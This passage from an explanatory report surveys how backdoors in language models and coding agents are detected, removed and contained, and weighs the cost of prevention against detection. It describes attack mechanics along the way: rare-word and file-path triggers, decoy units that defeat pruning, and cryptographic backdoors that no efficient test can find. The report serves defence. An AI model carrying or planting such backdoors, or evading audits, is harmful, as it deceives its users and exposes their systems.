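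An audit works only if the auditor happens to activate the planted behaviour. This is very unlikely when the trigger is a string of rare punctuation marks, but a company can improve its chances with triggers that occur in normal work by running tests on a copy of its own systems. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor, for example, worked in about half of single attempts in their largest agent, so a company with such paths on its machines would probably have found it after a few tests.

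### Pruning inactive units

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg proposed an early method, fine-pruning, in 2018. It needs the model's weights and some clean inputs:

1. Run the clean inputs through the network and record the average activity of every unit in one of its later layers.
2. Remove the least active unit, then the next, checking the network's accuracy on clean inputs along the way.
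3. Stop when accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable amount.
4. Fine-tune what remains on clean data.

Units that respond to the trigger should be mostly inactive when it is absent, so pruning the units that are least active on clean inputs should remove them early. Liu and colleagues tested fine-pruning on backdoors in systems that recognised faces, speech and traffic signs. In the best cases, it cut the attack success rate to 0% while reducing accuracy on clean inputs by only 0.4%. It was less effective on traffic signs, where the backdoor still worked more than a quarter of the time.

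They also designed an attack against pruning. The attacker prunes the inactive units, trains the remaining ones on clean and poisoned data together, then puts the inactive units back as decoys. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys, but the backdoor stays in units that the network needs for ordinary inputs. Fine-pruning therefore ends with fine-tuning, which can change these shared units. But clean fine-tuning may leave a backdoor in place, as the earlier experiments on post-training found, and then neither step removes it.

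In language models, backdoors and ordinary behaviour may share units even without special effort by the attacker. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites the group's earlier finding that, in models that switch language after a trigger, the parts that responded to the trigger were largely the same ones that normally determine the model's output language. Deleting them could stop the attack but might also damage the model's French. Pruning should work better against Lazarus, because its neurons are almost inactive on clean inputs.

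### Planting a backdoor in order to remove another

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a newer approach that relies on what backdoors have in common. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that any unknown backdoors will fade too. In June 2026, Bouger and colleagues tested whether removing one backdoor weakens others.

They used six models from three families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors, in four pairs:

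- Two switched the output to French or German.
- Two made the output describe something positive or negative.
- Two produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
- Two put the rest of the text in capitals or in lower case.

Every trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 updates on ordinary web text, with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the documents. The text continued normally after the trigger, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. The 20 updates used about 84 million tokens, but only around 200 of the training sequences contained the trigger.

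In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers had no effect, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the suppression. Higher learning rates and more trigger examples made the suppression stronger.

In the same Llama model, the two fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after the researchers had removed backdoors of other types. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. Making a coding agent run one particular command is more like making a model produce a fixed sentence than making it switch languages, so this method might not work well against a backdoor of that kind. Microsoft's scanner, by contrast, works best on fixed outputs.

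To see why some removals spread and others didn't, the researchers measured how each one changed the model's response to a given trigger. For backdoor b and the removal of another backdoor b′, they calculated

D = Σ |d_b′ − d_b|,

where d_b is how much removing b changes the activity of one part of the model when b's trigger is present, and d_b′ is how much removing b′ changes it. The sum covers all the attention heads (the parts that pass information between tokens) and the other main blocks. When D was small, b usually stopped working. The correlation between D and b's remaining success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models. A defender can't calculate D for an unknown backdoor, though, because that requires removing b directly first.

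In the Qwen and Llama models, the researchers planted all eight backdoors together in a short training run, whereas a defender would add a new backdoor to a model that already had one. The Gaperon models are closer to the defender's situation because their developers put the French and German backdoors into the pretraining data, and the researchers added the other six later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the new lower-case backdoor weakened both older ones. This is the most relevant result for data poisoning, but the Gaperon triggers may still have been more alike than an attacker's and a defender's would be.

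All the main tests used three-word triggers, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd groups of three words. In another test, the researchers replaced the trigger of the positive backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. These two backdoors had not strongly affected each other before the change, so the test doesn't settle whether the models had learned to ignore three-word groups. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor that changes a model differently from common ones.

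Removing the backdoors reduced general ability only slightly, but planting them sometimes reduced it more. After the training that planted all eight backdoors, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 60.3% to 54.0% on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge. The larger Qwen model fell from 74.7% to 70.0%, while the larger Llama model lost less than a point. Bouger and colleagues attribute the losses to the extra training text, but every version they compared, including the control, had already gone through the planting stage. A defender who plants a backdoor in a finished model could see a similar loss.

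It is also unclear whether the suppressed backdoors are permanently removed, and Bouger and colleagues did not test whether further training restores them. Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making models unlearn dangerous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### Learning unrelated data, then unlearning it

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach, but adds and removes harmless material. The defender trains the suspect model on science questions, then makes it unlearn them, while also training it on general trivia questions to preserve its ordinary performance.

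They tried two ways of unlearning. One was gradient ascent on the science answers. The other, which they call rotation, reverses the model's internal representation of the science questions. If h₀ is the original representation and h the current one, it minimises

1 − cos(h, −h₀),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this one can't exceed 2.

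The triggers included typing errors, repeated words, phrases and other patterns, and the planted outputs included hate speech and misinformation. The table shows attack success rates before and after repair, and perplexity on a set of simple stories, where lower is better.

| Model family | Attack success before | After ascent | After rotation | Perplexity before | After ascent | After rotation |
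|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 93.6% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 5.73 | 10.52 | 6.39 |
| Llama | 93.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 5.83 | 11.37 | 7.28 |
| Qwen | 98.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 5.50 | 9.16 | 6.13 |

Rotation reduced the attack success rate to about 1% and raised perplexity by 11% to 25%. In the same comparison, Locphylax, an earlier method that plants and removes artificial triggers, left attack success rates of 13% to 27%.

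These are the best removal figures for language models in this group of studies, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers planted all the backdoors by fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues had removed such a backdoor with clean fine-tuning alone. The trivia questions came from the same dataset the researchers had used as clean data when planting the backdoors, and a defender wouldn't normally know what the attacker had used. They also don't report what the trivia questions would have achieved alone, so it is hard to say how much the unlearning step contributed.

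The paper gives inconsistent model sizes, with Llama at 1 billion parameters in the text and 8 billion in the results. It doesn't test the method against an attacker who prepares for it.

BackFlush also includes a detection test based on the observation that a backdoored model learns new backdoors more easily than a clean one. The defender starts training the suspect model and a clean reference model on the same artificial backdoor. If the suspect's loss at the start is lower than the reference's by more than some threshold, the defender treats the suspect as backdoored. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the difference appeared whether the model already had one backdoor or nine. Rachapudi and colleagues don't report detection or false alarm rates for a collection of models. Many downloaders also lack a clean reference model, and those who have one could often use it instead of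 the suspect.

### Training a model to ignore an estimated trigger

Unlearning can also change a backdoor's target label without removing the backdoor. Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier label every article containing it as sport. Gradient ascent makes "sport" less likely but doesn't determine which label replaces it, so the trigger may start producing "business". The success rate of the original attack then falls to zero even though the trigger still controls the label.

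Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, avoid this by training the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. For a clean text x and the same text with the trigger, xᵗ, their method minimises

L = L_clean + λ₁·L_pred + λ₂·L_rep + λ₃·‖θ − θ₀‖².

L_clean is the ordinary loss on clean text. L_pred measures the difference between the model's predictions for x and xᵗ, and L_rep measures the difference between its internal representations of them. The last term keeps the weights θ close to their original values θ₀.

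Chapagain and colleagues tested their repair method on text classifiers based on five language models, from 66 million to about 7 billion parameters, with three types of backdoor. They compared each repaired model's accuracy on text with triggers to that of a model retrained on clean data. Their method came closer to the retrained model than the best competing method did in 30 of 45 settings, and accuracy on clean text mostly remained high.

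Backdoors triggered by sentence structure were the hardest to remove. On news articles rewritten in the trigger's sentence pattern, the repaired Mistral model was 46.8% accurate, compared with 78.5% for the retrained one.

This method needs more information than someone who downloads a model usually has. The researchers first ran a detector on the poisoned training data and estimated the trigger from the examples it flagged. They did not measure how often the detector was wrong, and an attacker who misled it could weaken the repair. They have not yet applied the method to models that write text.

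Latent adversarial training doesn't require an estimate of the trigger. The defender disturbs the model's activations in whatever way best produces the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. A real trigger that acts on the model in a similar way should then stop working. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* credits a targeted version with better backdoor removal in the models tested. This version requires the defender to supply examples of the unwanted behaviour, which is easier for hate speech than for an ordinary-looking command.

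### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any test that runs in a realistic amount of time, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a step to a classifier that treats part of each input as a signature on the rest and checks it with a public key. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it gives its normal one. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so a tester who can run the model but not look inside it has almost no chance of finding an input that activates the backdoor.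 But someone with access to the weights might notice the signature check.

Another construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and training data. It applies to a simple kind of classifier whose first layer consists of random numbers that never change during training. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern, then trains the rest honestly. To distinguish them from ordinary random numbers, a defender would have to solve a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

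Both constructions assume that the attacker supplies the model or controls its training. Someone who can only plant web pages can't add a signature check or choose a model's initial values, so these proofs don't show that data poisoning can create undetectable backdoors. They are more relevant to downloaded models, because they rule out an efficient scanner that can find every possible backdoor.

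Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied a slightly different problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). Their defender has to recognise a triggered input when it arrives, and the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. They proved that efficient detection is possible for any type of function that a program can learn efficiently from examples, but that under strong cryptographic assumptions it is impossible for general programs of practical size. Efficient detection may or may not be possible for real language models.

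### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved this for problems where the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function f of the input, so that

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. A defender who distrusts the model's answer to x can pick r at random, ask the model about x + r and r, and subtract the second answer from the first. Neither input is likely to contain the trigger, even if x does. Repeating this with other random values and combining the results reduces the effect of any mistakes. The defender needs no access to the weights and never learns whether there was a backdoor.

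The proof assumes that the model is accurate on most inputs and that the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. Another method takes more computation but removes backdoors for all inputs at once, under a different assumption about the correct answers. Neither assumption holds for ordinary language, and a user can't add random text to a prompt and then subtract its effect from the reply.

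The nearest practical equivalent is to paraphrase a prompt before giving it to the model. Bouger and colleagues list this among existing defences. Like rewriting the training data, it would probably remove odd strings but not file paths.

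## Choosing measures by cost and coverage

No measure stops every kind of poisoning, and many organisations can apply only a few measures. Which ones are worth paying for depends on how poison is likely to arrive and how much harm a missed attack would cause.

### Matching measures to attacks

The table pairs six situations with the measure that covers each most directly and the repair that remains if that measure fails.

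| Situation | Prevention | Repair that remains | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker buys an expired domain listed in an image dataset | Check each image against a hash from the dataset's maintainer | Delete every image from that domain and retrain | The maintainer publishes hashes; the developer checks them and retrains |
| An attacker times a bad wiki edit to land in a snapshot | Copy articles in random order, or delay the snapshot and apply corrections | Restore the corrected articles and retrain | The wiki's operator changes the snapshot; the developer can also apply later corrections, and retrains |
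| An attacker posts comments across many sites | Remove comments or give them less weight; compare successive crawls | Delete all comments and retrain; clean fine-tuning may weaken a planted preference | The developer; site owners can also moderate |
| A purchased fine-tuning set contains poison | Vet the supplier, verify signatures and screen the examples | Go back to the model from before fine-tuning and repeat the work without the set | The supplier signs; the buyer does the rest |
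| Someone tampers with a model file | Verify the publisher's signature before loading the file | Replace the file with a clean copy | The publisher signs; anyone with the file can verify and replace it |
| A downloaded model has an unknown history | Choose a model with signed files and published training data | Scan for a backdoor and try to remove it, or replace the model | The downloader, who usually can't retrain the model |

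Repair is easy when a clean version of the model already exists. A company with a tampered file can download a clean copy if the publisher signed one. The buyer of a poisoned fine-tuning set can return to the model from before fine-tuning. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), the average fine-tune through OpenAI's paid service cost $120, so starting again at that scale is cheap.

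Poison in pretraining data is much more expensive to remove, but the developer doesn't always have to identify each poisoned document. Retraining fails if too much of the poison stays in the data, as Goel and colleagues found when they identified less than 80% of it. A developer who knows that the poison arrived in comments can instead delete every comment section. This also deletes a lot of harmless text, and it works only if the poison did arrive that way.

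Some prevention is outside the model developer's control. Graf and colleagues suggest that website owners require accounts, limit how fast anyone can post, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. Owners already have a reason to do this, since spam annoys their readers. A change to the most common blogging software could protect many sites at once.

Someone who downloads an unknown model has the weakest options, because scanning it for backdoors is difficult. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that measures how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. It flagged every backdoored model in the study, but also two of six clean models, which had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. But a downloader who doesn't know how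 a model was trained could run into other differences that nobody has corrected for. Also, for one of the three model families, the alarm threshold was based on a single clean model.

The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) works without a clean original for comparison, but it labelled clean models as suspicious. Its first test covered only three backdoored models and five clean ones, which is too few to measure accuracy.

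### What training runs cost

Most published training costs are estimates. The Allen Institute's report *Olmo 3* puts the cost of training the 32-billion-parameter version of its model at $2.75 million, based on about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors and an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour. It also quotes $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3, a larger Chinese model.

Post-training took about nine of the 56 days. If only the post-training data had been poisoned, repeating that stage would have cost at most about $440,000 at the same assumed price.

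Leading developers spend far more. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, reported totals of $141 million and $216 million in stock-market filings. Final runs took an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's total and 12.3% of Z.ai's, or roughly $32 million and $27 million, each spread over several models.

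A developer who retrains a poisoned model repeats the final training run, but not the experiments that produced the training recipe. Retraining should therefore cost a fraction of what the model cost to develop, but it delays other work planned for the same processors.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026. The most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year, so retraining a leading model is getting steadily more expensive.

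### What screening and audits cost

Rule-based filters are very cheap, but they rarely catch fluent poisoned text. The Olmo developers spent about $11,300, or 0.4% of the estimated training cost, running theirs over 252.6 billion web documents. *FLUX* (2026) compared three filtering pipelines and found that they used between 47 and 301 processor-hours per terabyte, so even an inefficient one costs little.

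Having a language model read every page costs more. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a model with half a billion parameters that labelled 23.6 billion web documents, or 24 trillion tokens. This took about 90,000 processor-hours, using 512 AMD processors for a week. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, it would cost about $180,000. However, the labels covered topic and quality, and a model that small might be bad at detecting poison.

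A stronger judge would cost far more. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) gives the peak list price of DeepSeek V4 Pro in September 2026 as $1.32 per million tokens read and $3.96 per million written. Reading 24 trillion tokens at that price would cost about $32 million, and writing a ten-token verdict on each document would add about $0.9 million. These estimates are rough, because a developer with its own processors would probably pay less and repeating the instructions with every document would raise the cost.

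The price of screening depends on the judge and the corpus, not on the model the developer plans to train. Screening 24 trillion tokens would cost $32 million, which is more than ten times the cost of training Olmo 3 but only about a tenth of the cost of a $300 million training run.

The earlier estimate that a judge as large as the new model would add about a third to the training computation assumes six operations per parameter per token for training and two for reading. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports about 8.3 operations for its own training runs, mainly because those runs repeated some calculations to save memory. With 8.3 operations for training, the judge would add about 24%.

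Developers can save money by sending only doubtful text to the expensive judge. *SynthSentry* (2026) does this when screening for AI-generated text. Its simple checks took at most 2.6 processor-hours per billion tokens, compared with at least 3,674 for a panel of three language models. About 37.6% of the batches of text were borderline, so using the panel on those alone cut its processor time by about 62%. A similar reduction would lower the $32 million estimate to about $12 million. But well-written poison is the kind that passes the simple checks, so it would never reach the judge.

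Almost anyone can afford to screen a fine-tuning set. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 checked 25,974 short TikTok comments for hate speech for $28. At that rate, checking 100,000 examples, each ten times as long, would cost roughly $1,000. Screening can still miss poison, though. An LLM judge missed nearly all of the subtler poison that Draganov and colleagues made.

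An automated audit can cost even less. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, an AI agent examined a fine-tuned model in several minutes for about $1, though longer audits cost more. The agent could also read the training data, which a downloader often can't. In one case, it took an unusual instruction from the poisoned dataset, gave it to the model and got back a phishing email.

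An audit by people seems to have no comparable public price. As a rough guide, three eight-hour days of reading a sample of the data would cost $2,400 at an assumed $100 an hour. A full investigation of a model and its supplier would cost much more.

### A formula for expected cost

A simple formula helps to compare spending on prevention with spending on detection:

E = P + q(1 − r)[dR + (1 − d)H].

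E is the expected cost and P is the price of prevention. q is the chance of a poisoning attack that would succeed without prevention, and r is the share of such attacks that prevention stops. If an attack gets past prevention, the developer finds the poison with probability d and then pays R to repair the model. If nobody finds it, the harm is H.

With the invented figures q = 5%, d = 30%, R = $10 million and H = $200 million, an attack that gets through costs an average of 0.3 × $10 million + 0.7 × $200 million = $143 million. Multiplying by 5% gives an expected loss of $7.15 million without prevention. Halving the number of successful attacks saves about $3.6 million, while raising d to 80% saves $4.75 million. If both improvements cost the same, detection is the better purchase here. Prevention would have to stop about two thirds of attacks to save as much.

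Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. Each row of the table changes one of the invented figures, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Change | Expected loss | Saved by halving attacks | Saved by raising detection to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.15 | 3.58 | 4.75 |
| Repair costs $150 million | 9.25 | 4.63 | 1.25 |
| Undetected harm is $20 million | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
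| Detection starts at 60% | 4.30 | 2.15 | 1.90 |
| The chance of an attack is 0.5% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Finding the poison saves the developer H − R, so detection is worth less as repair becomes more expensive. This favours prevention for very large models, unless the harm they could do grows as fast as their training cost. The value of q determines whether either purchase is worth the money, but not which is better. Nobody has a good estimate of q because there is little evidence about real backdoor attacks.

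The savings from prevention and detection also overlap, because once prevention stops an attack, there is nothing left to detect. With the original figures, doing both saves $5.95 million, less than the $8.3 million total of the separate savings.

With those figures, even perfect prevention saves at most $7.15 million, so a $32 million screen isn't worth buying for one model. The $180,000 screen pays for itself if it stops more than about 2.5% of attacks. Each extra percentage point of detection is worth $95,000, which would pay for many automated audits.

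### Where the formula misleads

The most serious problem is that the formula assumes that repair always works. In practice, a repair may leave part of the backdoor in place, or the developer may find the poison only after it has done some damage. Let s be the share of H that remains despite detection and repair. The expected cost becomes

E = P + q(1 − r)[d(R + sH) + (1 − d)H].

If s is 50%, halving successful attacks saves $4.3 million, while raising detection to 80% saves $2.25 million. The savings are equal when s is about 18%, so with these invented figures, improving detection saves more only if detection and repair together prevent more than about 82% of the harm. Many of the unlearning results would fall short of that, but retraining without the poison could achieve it if the developer acted early enough.

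A filter's recall is also different from r. If a filter catches 90% of the poison but lets through enough for the attack to work, r is zero. And r may fall after the developer has paid for a defence, because attackers can respond by planting more documents or choosing another route.

The formula treats all the costs as if one organisation paid them. A developer pays for screening, but the users of a backdoored coding agent may suffer most of the harm. If the developer counts only its own losses, H will be too small and the developer will spend too little on either kind of defence. The formula also uses an average loss, which doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. A 5% chance of losing $143 million is an average loss of $7.15 million, but a company that can't survive the larger loss should pay more than the average to avoid it.

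### The case for spending on prevention first

Prevention can work without anyone understanding the attack, whereas repair usually requires the poisoned examples, the trigger or some idea of the planted behaviour. Even then, repair is unreliable. None of the unlearning methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested removed every type of poison, and clean post-training left a strong backdoor in the largest agents that Hu and colleagues trained.

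A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether a repair has removed the backdoor. If the repair failed, the developer may release the model with more confidence than before, even though it still has the backdoor.

When a model's developer prevents poisoning, the companies that fine-tune the model are protected too. Thousands of companies may fine-tune the same downloaded model, and none of them can remove a document from its pretraining data. The developer can do this once for all of them, and can spread the cost by reusing the cleaned corpus for later models.

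Checking hashes and dropping comment sections take so little computation that they hardly need a forecast of attacks to justify them, though they do lose some clean data. The argument is weaker for screening that takes a lot of computation, because it is hard to know how many attacks a judge would stop.

### The case for spending on detection and repair first

A filter has to stop attacks that nobody has described yet, and it checks each document only once. If the developer publishes its filtering tools, as open projects do, an attacker can test poison against them before posting it.

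There are many more chances to detect a backdoor than to prevent one. Developers can scan a model before release, outsiders can audit it, and users can report strange behaviour while it is in use. Ten independent checks, each with a 10% chance of finding a backdoor, would together find it about 65% of the time. Real checks tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would be lower. Still, one success can be enough, because a developer who knows the trigger can search the training data for its source and warn everyone who uses the model.

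Some monitoring adds almost nothing to running costs. Many services speed up a large model with a small draft model, which predicts the next few tokens for the large one to accept or reject. *SpecGuard* (2026) monitors the acceptance rate for a drop, which suggests that a backdoor has made the large model produce something unexpected. It gives some false alarms, mostly on short answers, and can't detect a trigger that fails to activate the backdoor. It may also miss an attack if the draft model has the same backdoor, which could happen if both models learned from the same poisoned corpus.

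Detection is also the only measure that can help once a model has been trained, and the only way to check whether prevention works. A developer who doesn't look for backdoors will report none, even if its filters let poisoned data through.

The choice between preventing poisoning and detecting it later depends mainly on whether a good repair exists. Detection makes sense for a tampered file or a purchased fine-tuning set, since the owner can go back to a clean model. It makes less sense for poison in pretraining data, where the reliable repair is to train the model again. Records of where data came from are useful in both cases, because developers can use them to exclude risky sources before training and to trace poison afterwards.

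### Limiting what a deployed model can do

If prevention and repair both fail, the organisation using a model can still limit the damage. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the more practical defence for coding agents, because nobody can guarantee clean data. Their backdoor can have many different triggers, but the agent must eventually run a command that downloads the attacker's script. They recommend several controls on that final step, although they did not test them:

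- A sandbox isolates the agent from the rest of the machine.
- Least privilege gives the agent only the permissions that its task requires.
- An allow-list restricts risky operations to those the organisation has approved.
- A person confirms dangerous commands, or a classifier checks them, before they run.

An agent that can't reach the attacker's server can't download the script, whatever the trigger was. If the script runs in a sandbox containing only a copy of one project, it can't read passwords stored elsewhere on the machine. These controls don't require access to the training data or weights, so even a customer who knows nothing about the model's history can use them.

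In the formula, such limits reduce H. With the original invented figures, cutting H from $200 million to $50 million would save $5.25 million, more than either halving successful attacks or raising detection to 80%. The limits can also improve detection. If the sandbox blocks a connection to an unfamiliar server and records what the agent had just read, an investigator may be able to work out the trigger.

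Controls on actions have gaps. An attacker could host the script on a site that programmers need, such as GitHub, which the organisation may have put on its allow-list. People who confirm dozens of commands a day may stop reading them carefully, especially when the malicious one looks like a routine installation. Tighter limits also make an agent less useful, so there is pressure to relax them.

Restricted permissions don't prevent harm from text, such as a planted preference for Boeing, which takes effect when somebody reads the answer. They also don't stop an agent from writing insecure code, because it can do so without taking any unusual action. Hu and colleagues did not test whether pretraining poison could make an agent add flaws tailored to each project. If it could, the code might run harmlessly in the sandbox and cause damage only after the company moved it to a system with full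 permissions, so the company would still have to review the code before using it.
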